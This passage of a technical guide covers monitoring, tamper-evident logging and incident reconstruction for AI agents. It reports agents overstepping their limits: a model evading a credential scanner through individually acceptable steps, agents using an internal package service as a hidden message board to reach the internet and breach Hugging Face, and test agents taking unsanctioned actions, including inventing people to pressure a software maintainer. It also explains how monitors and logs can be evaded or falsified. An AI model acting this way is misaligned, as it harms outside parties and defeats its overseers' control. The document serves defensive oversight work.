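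| Statistical anomaly detection | Departures from past behaviour, including ones nobody thought to forbid | Harm within the normal range; behaviour that was harmful from the start | A store of past records; false alarms after every legitimate change |
| Model-based reviewer | Harm that depends on context, such as an action the user never asked for | Actions whose permission it misjudges; cases where the text it reads misleads it | A model call and a delay for each review |

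The simplest anomaly detector measures how far a value *x* lies from its past average μ, in units of the standard deviation σ (the typical spread): *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ. Suppose the tester's runs send out 20 kB of data on average, with a standard deviation of 5 kB, and the detector raises an alert when *z* exceeds 4. It would raise no alert for a run that sent less than 40 kB, so it would miss the helper's 1.8 kB. A detector that looked for new destinations would catch the connection, but it would also raise an alert whenever a library moved its test data to another server.

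Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, describes the same problem in monitoring software releases. General measures of a service's health are so noisy that applying them to every service produces poor alerts, which people learn to ignore. In his prototype, an agent reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan. Ordinary software carries out the plan, and an agent investigates anything the software flags before escalating to a person. He found that this gave cleaner signals and used far fewer tokens than letting an agent do all the monitoring, though he gives no figures. A team could do the same for the library job by having a model list the downloads that the new version's tests should make. A person would need to approve the list, because the model would be relying on the library's own text.

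Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of a model-based classifier, in daily use, that checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call, or the tools' output, where an attacker could plant instructions. A fast first stage either passes a call or flags it, and errs towards flagging. A second stage reasons about each flagged call before deciding whether to block it.

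On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate for dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where somebody had refused the action or flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

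In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a change request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall. A written authority boundary would help, because a program could look up the permission and the model would only have to assess what the action does.

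### Calls, runs and groups of agents

Some harm appears only in a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model got around the scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alert was false.

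OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process that the agent had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. The comparison is also approximate, because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

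A run that spans several agents needs checks where they hand work over. The coordinator's request looks like an instruction from the user in the tester's own record, so even an improper request would appear authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks a task when one agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the sub-agent finishes, in case the sub-agent read something that took control of it. The first check can block the task, but the second only adds a warning to the results.

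Other harm appears only across runs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack quotes the first message on the agents' improvised board, in which an agent asked others to upload a missing file. A reviewer who saw only that run would have had little reason to worry. A group monitor would count how many runs read something that an unrelated run had written, and would add up small amounts of data sent by different runs. If 200 runs each sent 10 kB to the same new address, none would exceed the tester's 40 kB threshold, but together they would have sent 2 MB.

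Each level needs its own score and threshold. Checks on single calls can act before any harm occurs, while checks on runs and groups have more evidence but produce results later.

### The base-rate sum

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alerts if harmful actions are rare enough. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is called precision:

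```
precision = d × H / (d × H + f × (N − H))

N = number of calls     d = detection rate
H = harmful calls       f = false-alarm rate
```

On an average day the reviewer catches 9.5 harmful calls (0.95 × 10) and flags about 1,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 999,990). Precision is 9.5/1,009.5, or 0.9%. Reading every alert, at five minutes each, would take the staff 84 hours a day.

Suppose the calls belong to 20,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer scores each run once at the same rates. It still catches 9.5 harmful cases but flags only about 20 harmless runs. Precision rises to 32%, and reading the alerts takes two and a half hours.

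To get this improvement, the reviewer has to judge each run as a whole. Suppose it scored every call instead, and the team flagged any run that contained a flagged call. The runs average 50 calls each, so if false alarms occur at random, a harmless run would have a 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, chance of at least one. About 975 harmless runs a day would then raise alerts. Because a run is longer and harder to assess than a call, the team has to measure whether the reviewer can judge whole runs with only 0.1% false alarms.

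A second reviewer can check the calls that the first one flags. With the same error rates as the first, it would confirm 9.0 of the 9.5 true alerts and only one of the 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 90%. This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. A harmless call that misled the first reviewer is then no more likely than any other harmless call to mislead the second, and a harmful call that one reviewer misses is no more likely than any other harmful call to get past the other.

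Reviewers that read the same text probably won't meet this condition. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier use the same model and prompt, apart from the final instruction. Going by its published rates, the second stage flagged about 5% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged (0.4% divided by 8.5%). At the same rate, 50 false alerts would remain here.

| What the company scores | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
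|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, one reviewer | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Runs, one reviewer | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| Calls, two independent reviewers | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| Calls, second reviewer confirms 5% of false alerts | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |

A second reviewer is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence from the first. For the library job, one reviewer could read the transcript and the other the system events.

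Low precision is tolerable when a false alarm does little harm. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, Anthropic's classifier would wrongly block about 4,000 of a million harmless calls. Most of these blocks need no human review, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The harness stops the agent and requests human input only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A team should therefore reserve pages, the urgent alerts that wake somebody up, for checks with high precision or for potential harm serious enough to justify many false alarms.

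### Monitoring at the laboratories

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and long sessions more closely than its research workloads, which included the agents behind the attack. It has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its most capable models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors read the model's actions, the order of those actions, and its written reasoning where it is available. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it expanded this coverage and strengthened its research systems.

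OpenAI and Anthropic also review tool calls before they run. Anthropic's classifier is the default for all internal use of Claude Code. In one internal case, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer for calls that require extra permissions. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked without this reviewer. OpenAI later ran it on some of the records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

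After the attack, OpenAI set a target of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page somebody at any hour. If the responders can't show conclusively within 30 more minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

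Under the second target, uncertainty leads to a pause, which is sensible when responders have little time to investigate. But this is practical only if severe alerts are rare. A company that got 20 false severe alerts a day might pause so much legitimate work that its staff started dismissing alerts too quickly. Together, the two targets allow an hour between detection and a pause. That is short compared with the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters, but far longer than the connection in the library job lasted.

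OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company revised the monitor after it knew what the attack looked like. It gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how many other alerts the team would have had to handle. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and OpenAI's staff had let similar evaluations continue or resume after alerts in June and early July.

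### The UK AI Security Institute case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 tests of seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

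On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The team in charge of the tests began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change request. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The response was quick, but detection was slow. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and the timeline of the worst run in AISI's technical report spans 34.5 hours (described in Willison, 2026). AISI's monitoring looked for unusual network traffic in general and had no information about what the agents were supposed to do. If the agent had never used Tor, its connections to GitHub would probably have looked ordinary, because the test allowed internet access. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents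 found and used the accounts it had left behind. A monitor that scored each run separately could easily have missed the link between these runs.

False alarms would have been a weak reason not to watch these tests closely. Misbehaviour occurred in 8% of the runs, so if a reviewer had a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate, about 99% of its alerts would have been correct. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

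### Stopping a run

A responder who receives an alert at night shouldn't have to find a manager before stopping an agent. OpenAI lets paged responders end the experiments concerned. It also plans to specify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. A reasonable rule is to let many people stop a run but only a few restart it. The user who started the job has a reason to want it finished, so for high-ranked actions someone else should approve the restart.

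Responders should preserve evidence before they delete anything. If a responder reacted to the alert in the library job by deleting the tester's container, the helper program and any files it had created would disappear too. A better order is:

1. Cut the sandbox's network, which limits the harm without erasing anything.
2. Suspend the processes and copy the memory and disk.
3. Revoke the credentials of the run and of any run it started.
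4. Hold the change request and the deployment.
5. End the run.

If the agent can still do damage elsewhere with its credentials, the third step, revoking them, should come first, since it doesn't destroy evidence on the machine. OpenAI's investigation shows the value of keeping files. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own incident, and this helped connect the two investigations.

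Revoking credentials works only if the agent can't create new ones. In July some of OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator tokens. They could make a new token whenever they needed one, so revoking the old tokens would not have kept them out. Responders have to replace such a key and look for any copies that the agents left in shared storage.

Sometimes a responder has to stop many runs at once. OpenAI is building a tool to halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task. The tool needs a complete inventory. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the model family behind the attack was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found and stopped one more version with little traffic. In the library job, the danger might come from the new library version rather than the tester. The responder should then stop every run that has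 installed that version, so the records need to be searchable by package as well as by agent.

### How much a person can oversee

A million tool calls a day is nearly 12 a second, so people can review only a tiny fraction of them. They also review poorly when they get many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding session. At one point the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

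Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code. But Claude Code's users also approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In the experiment, the testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Adding a person to approve each command would therefore have helped even less than the overall rates suggest.

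People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may only be stating a preference about how to do the work, but they are at least reading the plan. For the library job, this is a reason to ask the engineer to approve the limits of the agent's authority at the start and the deployment at the end, with an alert in between only if something goes wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

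### Testing with planted events

If a monitor raises no alerts, the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be broken. A team can test the monitor with the same harmless connection it uses to check its recorder, or plant other events that should trigger an alert, such as a test program using a password that grants no access. OpenAI is adding automated probers, which test its controls regularly, and tripwires, which are decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch.

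The test should continue until the run is stopped. For each planted event, the team records when the event happened, when the monitor received it, when the alert went out, when a person responded and when the run stopped. The team has to start timing at the event. AISI's one hour, for example, was timed from the alert and left out the days before it. Some tests should happen at night and without warning to the people on call, or the measured times will be too short. The team should also check that the stop worked by having the test program try to connect again.

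If the monitor catches every planted event, the team can work out how high the miss rate could still be. With a miss rate of *m*, the chance of catching *n* independent events in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − m)^n = 0.05
        m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
          ≈ 3/n     (because ln 20 is about 3)
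```

After 30 tests without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1%. To support the 95% detection rate used in the base-rate sum, a team needs about 60 tests in a row without a miss. If the monitor misses once in *n* tests, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4.7/*n*.

For very small numbers, the exact formula is better than 3/*n*. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

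The bound applies only to events like the ones the team planted. Sixty connections to the same test address mainly show that the monitor catches connections to that address. If the team splits the 60 tests equally among six kinds of event, each kind gets only ten, and its miss rate could still be about 26%. Real incidents can also be harder to detect than planted ones, so the team should add replays of its own past incidents. It should repeat the tests whenever the agents, the monitor or the record format changes.

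## Keeping records intact, private and affordable

Planted events show whether records reach the monitor, but not whether somebody can change them afterwards. Suppose the only transcript of the library job's test run is a file on the tester's machine, where the tester has a shell. A hidden prompt could make the tester remove the test command from the file or delete the file. The joint guidance of May 2026 warns that a faulty or malicious agent may delete audit trails, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026). The July 2026 incident involved altered transcripts.

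### Moving records out of reach

The harness can send each record to another machine immediately after writing it. If an agent later edits the local file, the copy doesn't change. The receiving storage should be append-only, which means programs can add records but can't change or delete them. It should also belong to a different account from the agent's, because an agent that found an administrator's credentials in its sandbox could use them to clear the storage. The credential in the tester's sandbox needs only the right to add records.

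If the connection to the storage fails, the company can stop the work or let it go on unrecorded, just as when a message recorder fails. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating highly capable agents. These include shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, and checking that logging works before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

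### How a hash chain exposes a change

Append-only storage still has an administrator, who may be able to alter it. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. Each entry *e* gets a hash *h*, computed from the entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The chain begins with a fixed value, *h*₀.

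The table shows three entries from the library job, with invented four-digit hashes. Somebody has changed the address in entry 2 to the package registry's address, and the last column shows what a verifier now computes.

| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash computed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator gives the tester its task | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | Helper connects to `files.example.net` | 91c7 | d05e |
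| 3 | Tester reports that all tests passed | 6b18 | 27f4 |

The verifier finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the forger replaces the stored 91c7 with d05e, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash depends on entry 2's. If the forger replaces entry 3's hash too, the chain is consistent again. The verifier can then detect the change only if somebody elsewhere has kept the old final hash, 6b18.

Deleting the latest entries is even easier. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain ending in 91c7, with no sign that a third existed. Detecting the deletion requires an anchor, a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept where the forger can't change it. An anchor reading "three entries, ending in 6b18" would expose both the deletion and the rewritten chain. Entries added since the last anchor aren't protected this way, so a company that anchors its log once an hour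 could lose up to an hour of entries without detecting it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that keeps its audit chain away from the agent's machine, and suggests anchoring the chain in locked storage or a public log. The choice depends on who needs convincing. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that an append-only log inside the operator's trust domain still requires people to trust the operator. That may be acceptable to the company's engineers, but the owner of the unlisted address would want an anchor that the company doesn't control.

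### One entry among a million

To check an early entry against the final hash of a chain, a verifier needs every later entry as well. That is slow for a long log, and it discloses records that may be confidential. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The recorder hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

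```
root = H(a, b)
   a = H(x1, x2)
   b = H(x3, x4)        x1 to x4 are the hashes of the four entries
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the verifier the entry, *x4* and *a*. The verifier hashes the entry to get *x3*, combines it with *x4* to get *b*, and combines *a* with *b*. If the result matches the anchored root, the entry was in the log when the company anchored the root.

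The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below it, so a proof for one entry among a million needs 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The owner of the unlisted address could use such a proof to check the company's record of the connection without seeing the rest of the log.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already uses Merkle trees for billions of certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same approach to agents' actions, explains that these logs also offer consistency proofs. These proofs show that an operator hasn't split the log into two conflicting versions.

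### A flight recorder for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that combines these methods. The prototype chains every event, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100 events, and writes a 32-byte value for each batch to a public blockchain.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event. Adding Merkle trees allowed the verifier to detect these too, because it could also compare each event with the hashes saved when its batch closed. The researchers note that detecting whether the end of the log is missing after a break-in still requires a copy on another machine.

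They also tested a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows each to different people. Each version is consistent by itself, so only the blockchain anchors exposed the fork.

Recording an event took about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds, which is little time compared with a model call that lasts several seconds. The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, though such fees fluctuate. They think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a blockchain is worthwhile only for disputes between parties that haven't agreed on a neutral third party.

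### True when written, and complete

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since the company anchored it, but the entry may have been false from the start, and the log may omit other events. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with the coding agent aider. They gave its harness a hash chain over its own record and then made the harness write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, although the harness left out a reply from the model in 14 of them and added a sentence the model had never written in the other 14.

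Unmodified software can leave gaps too. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. An auditor reading the record would see no sign that anything was missing.

Reading more carefully helps only a little. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then showed the altered and original versions to language models and people. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. People, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

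A second, independent record worked far better. From outside the harness, the researchers logged its traffic with the model, as well as processes and file changes. They then compared this log with the harness's own record. Text that appears only in the outside log suggests an omission from the harness's record, and text that appears only in the harness's record suggests a fabrication.

This comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records. In a later test of 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented text in the 84 unaltered records. The rules need tuning. In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added more exceptions for text that a harness can legitimately write by itself.

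None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the framework's own software. A company therefore has to add a second source itself, such as records from a gateway or system events.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor can't tell which happened without another record.

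Zhao also proves that, in a simple model where the audited party can omit actions from its own log, no signature or hash chain over the log can establish that every action followed a policy. An omitted violation would leave the log unchanged. But one email from the agent with no matching approval is enough to disprove the claim that every action followed the policy, provided the approval log is complete.

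### Passwords, personal data and planted text

Fuller records are also more useful to a thief. A transcript of the library job might contain the password in `config/test.env`, the engineer's name and the company's unpublished code. If the tests use real customer data, their output may contain that as well. Each way of protecting this content makes an investigation harder:

| Measure | What it does | Cost to an investigator |
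|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Replaces secrets and personal data with a marker | Nobody can recover the original, even if the filter removed too much |
| Keyed hash | Replaces a secret with a fingerprint that only a key holder can compute | The investigator can test a known value but can't read an unknown one |
| Encryption | Makes content unreadable without a key | Search is slower, and losing the key means losing the content |
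| Access rules | Limit who can open which records | A responder may have to wait for permission |
| Separate storage of content | Keeps prompts and results apart from the trace | There is a second system to query, and its content may already be gone |

If a proxy had saved the 1.8 kB that the helper program sent to the unlisted address, with passwords redacted, the responder would know that a password had left the company but not which one to replace. If the proxy had instead replaced each password with a keyed hash, the responder could compute the hash of each current password and look for a match. The hashes need a key because a thief who stole ordinary hashes could guess short passwords and check the guesses.

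In urgent cases, the company can let a responder open protected content immediately if the system records each access and notifies a second person. Otherwise, waiting for access could use up the half hour the responder has to decide whether an alert is false.

A hash chain breaks if an entry disappears, so *aiAuthZ* deletes old content without removing its entry. This works because the system hashes a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the system clears the content, keeps the entry and its hash, and logs the deletion. The chain remains valid, and an auditor can still see that a decision took place and what its outcome was.

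Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event, because the software derives that key from one shared by the whole batch, and anyone with the shared key can compute it again. Deleting the shared key has the same problem, because the software derives it from a master key. A company that needs reliable deletion would do better with an independent random key for each event.

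Text planted in the records can mislead a model that reviews them later, as it can in live monitoring. Redaction won't remove a sentence such as "This run has been reviewed and is safe", because it contains no secret. The team can limit the harm by giving the reviewing model only the fields it needs and no tools that change anything.

The reviewer's summary should never replace the original record. In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a Logging Reference Architecture for federal agencies. It treats AI output as derived data, not an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

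### The volume

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock. Each takes 200 steps an hour, and each step adds 8 kB to the records:

```
1,000 agents × 200 steps × 8 kB  =  1.6 GB an hour
1.6 GB × 24 hours                =  38.4 GB a day
38.4 GB × 180 days               =  6,912 GB, or about 6.9 TB
```

This would fit on one large hard disk. Storing the whole conversation again at every step would multiply the volume of a 200-step run about a hundredfold and bring the daily total to 3.9 TB. The independent second record that Dai and colleagues used needs 1.08 times the size of the record it checks, which would add 7.5 TB here. Their own copy took up 2.78 times the size, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at each step and the researchers kept every version.

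Keeping records quickly searchable usually costs more than storing them. CISA's architecture separates records that analysts must be able to search immediately from those they only need to retrieve, and it identifies which records must be protected from any change. The federal baseline is six months searchable and a year retrievable. For this company, that means 6.9 TB in the searchable system and another 7.1 TB in cheaper storage. CISA also warns against using the search platform as the only store, since it may discard details when it takes records in.

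Recent incidents are a reason to keep records for longer than a few weeks. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, reports that nobody detected a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A company that deleted its records after 90 days would have had none left by the time a case like Google's was confirmed.

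### Sampling before or after the event

A team that can't afford to keep everything can keep a random sample, or wait until each run ends and then decide whether to keep it in full. Suppose the 4.8 million steps a day come from 96,000 runs of 50 steps, and 10 of these runs are harmful. As in the base-rate calculation, the monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| What the company keeps | Harmful runs kept per day | Volume in 180 days |
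|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 6.9 TB |
| A random 1% of runs | 0.1 | 69 GB |
| Flagged runs, and a random 1% of the rest | 9.5 | 77 GB |

Choosing which runs to keep after they happen preserves 95 times as many harmful runs as random sampling, for about 11% more storage. Sampling single steps would be worse than either method. If the harm consists of a sequence of three steps, a 1% sample of steps has a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three.

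To choose which records to keep once a run is over, the company has to hold them all until the monitor has assessed the run. It must also keep or discard all of a job's records together, using their shared trace identifier, or it might keep the tester's records and discard the coordinator's. The random 1% is still useful because people can read some of those runs to estimate how much the monitor misses.

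The weakness of this method is that it depends on what the monitor had detected at the time. If a harmful run that the monitor missed came to light 72 days later, there would be a 99% chance that the company had already deleted the run's records. The full volume, 6.9 TB, is small enough that the company should probably keep everything for 180 days and use sampling only for the searchable copy. A company with 100 times as many agents could keep a short entry for every step and sample only the content. At 512 bytes each, as in Agent Flight Recorder, these entries would take up 6.4% of the full volume.

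### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events over their lifetime. These events must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

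These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

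As Zhao notes, whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it. The ability to do many kinds of work doesn't alone make it high-risk. The logging duties probably don't cover the library job, which is routine software maintenance, but they would apply if the company had the same coordinator rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties. A company whose agents accept open-ended requests therefore needs to block high-risk uses or prepare the logs for them.

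Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, though technical standards may fill in some details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but only from software that follows the draft.

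Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may log only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month requirement therefore doesn't justify keeping every prompt indefinitely. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. A company needs a reason and a deletion date for each kind of record. It may be able to justify keeping short entries for a year, but full prompts for much less time.

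### US rules and calls for real-time monitoring

US federal logging rules of this kind apply mainly to the government. Memorandum M-26-14 from the White House budget office sets requirements for federal civilian agencies, and CISA offers its architecture to other organisations only as a benchmark. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it doesn't prescribe how to log agents.

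The voluntary practices of October 2026 are more specific about agents. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that they call for tamper-resistant logs, trusted timestamps, monitoring tools that the agent can't reach, and records of actions that a control blocked. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Actions caused by a hidden prompt count as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An operator that deletes the text its agents read may therefore be unable to tell whether an event was a control incident.

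According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, which could lead it to update SP 800-92, its guide to log management.

EU and US authorities are calling for real-time monitoring of agents, according to t3n (2026), but common agent frameworks don't reliably supply the data for it. A buyer can test this by starting a ten-minute command and checking whether any record of it arrives before the command ends.

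## Reconstructing an incident from the records

If nobody has altered or deleted the records, investigators can use them to work out what a group of agents did, whom they affected and why nobody stopped them earlier. The work has eight steps:

1. Preserve records, machines and outside accounts before anyone cleans them up.
2. Collect evidence from sources that don't depend on each other.
3. Link the names, accounts and credentials in one source to those in another.
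4. Put all times on one clock.
5. Measure how much of the activity the records cover.
6. Trace causes backwards from the harm.
7. State what remains uncertain.
8. Notify the people and organisations affected.

The steps overlap in practice, and notification shouldn't wait for the rest. Someone whose password has leaked needs to change it long before investigators can explain how it leaked.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful case because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers all published accounts of it. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they used Artifactory, the internal package service, to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's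 production systems.

### The signals from May to July

The technical report by OpenAI lists several signals that came before the company knew its own agents were responsible.

| Date | Source | What it showed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Observation by an internal team | An agent using the message board; disallowed internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
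| 27 June | Security monitoring tool | A port sweep, in which a program looks for services that answer on a network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Alert after Artifactory went down | An unauthorised user and administrator-level changes | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and built a new instance; tests resumed on 7 July |
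| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, about its own data |
| 19 July | Security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related calls from accounts tied to Artifactory | Responders traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Files preserved from an outside storage account | Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced | The companies connected their investigations |

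OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue on 27 June. One likely reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so a port sweep during a run would not have looked unusual.

The responders who handled that alert knew about the message board. But OpenAI says that when the outage happened a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. The staff who dealt with the outage fixed the weaknesses they found in Artifactory. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents were exchanging messages through the new instance.

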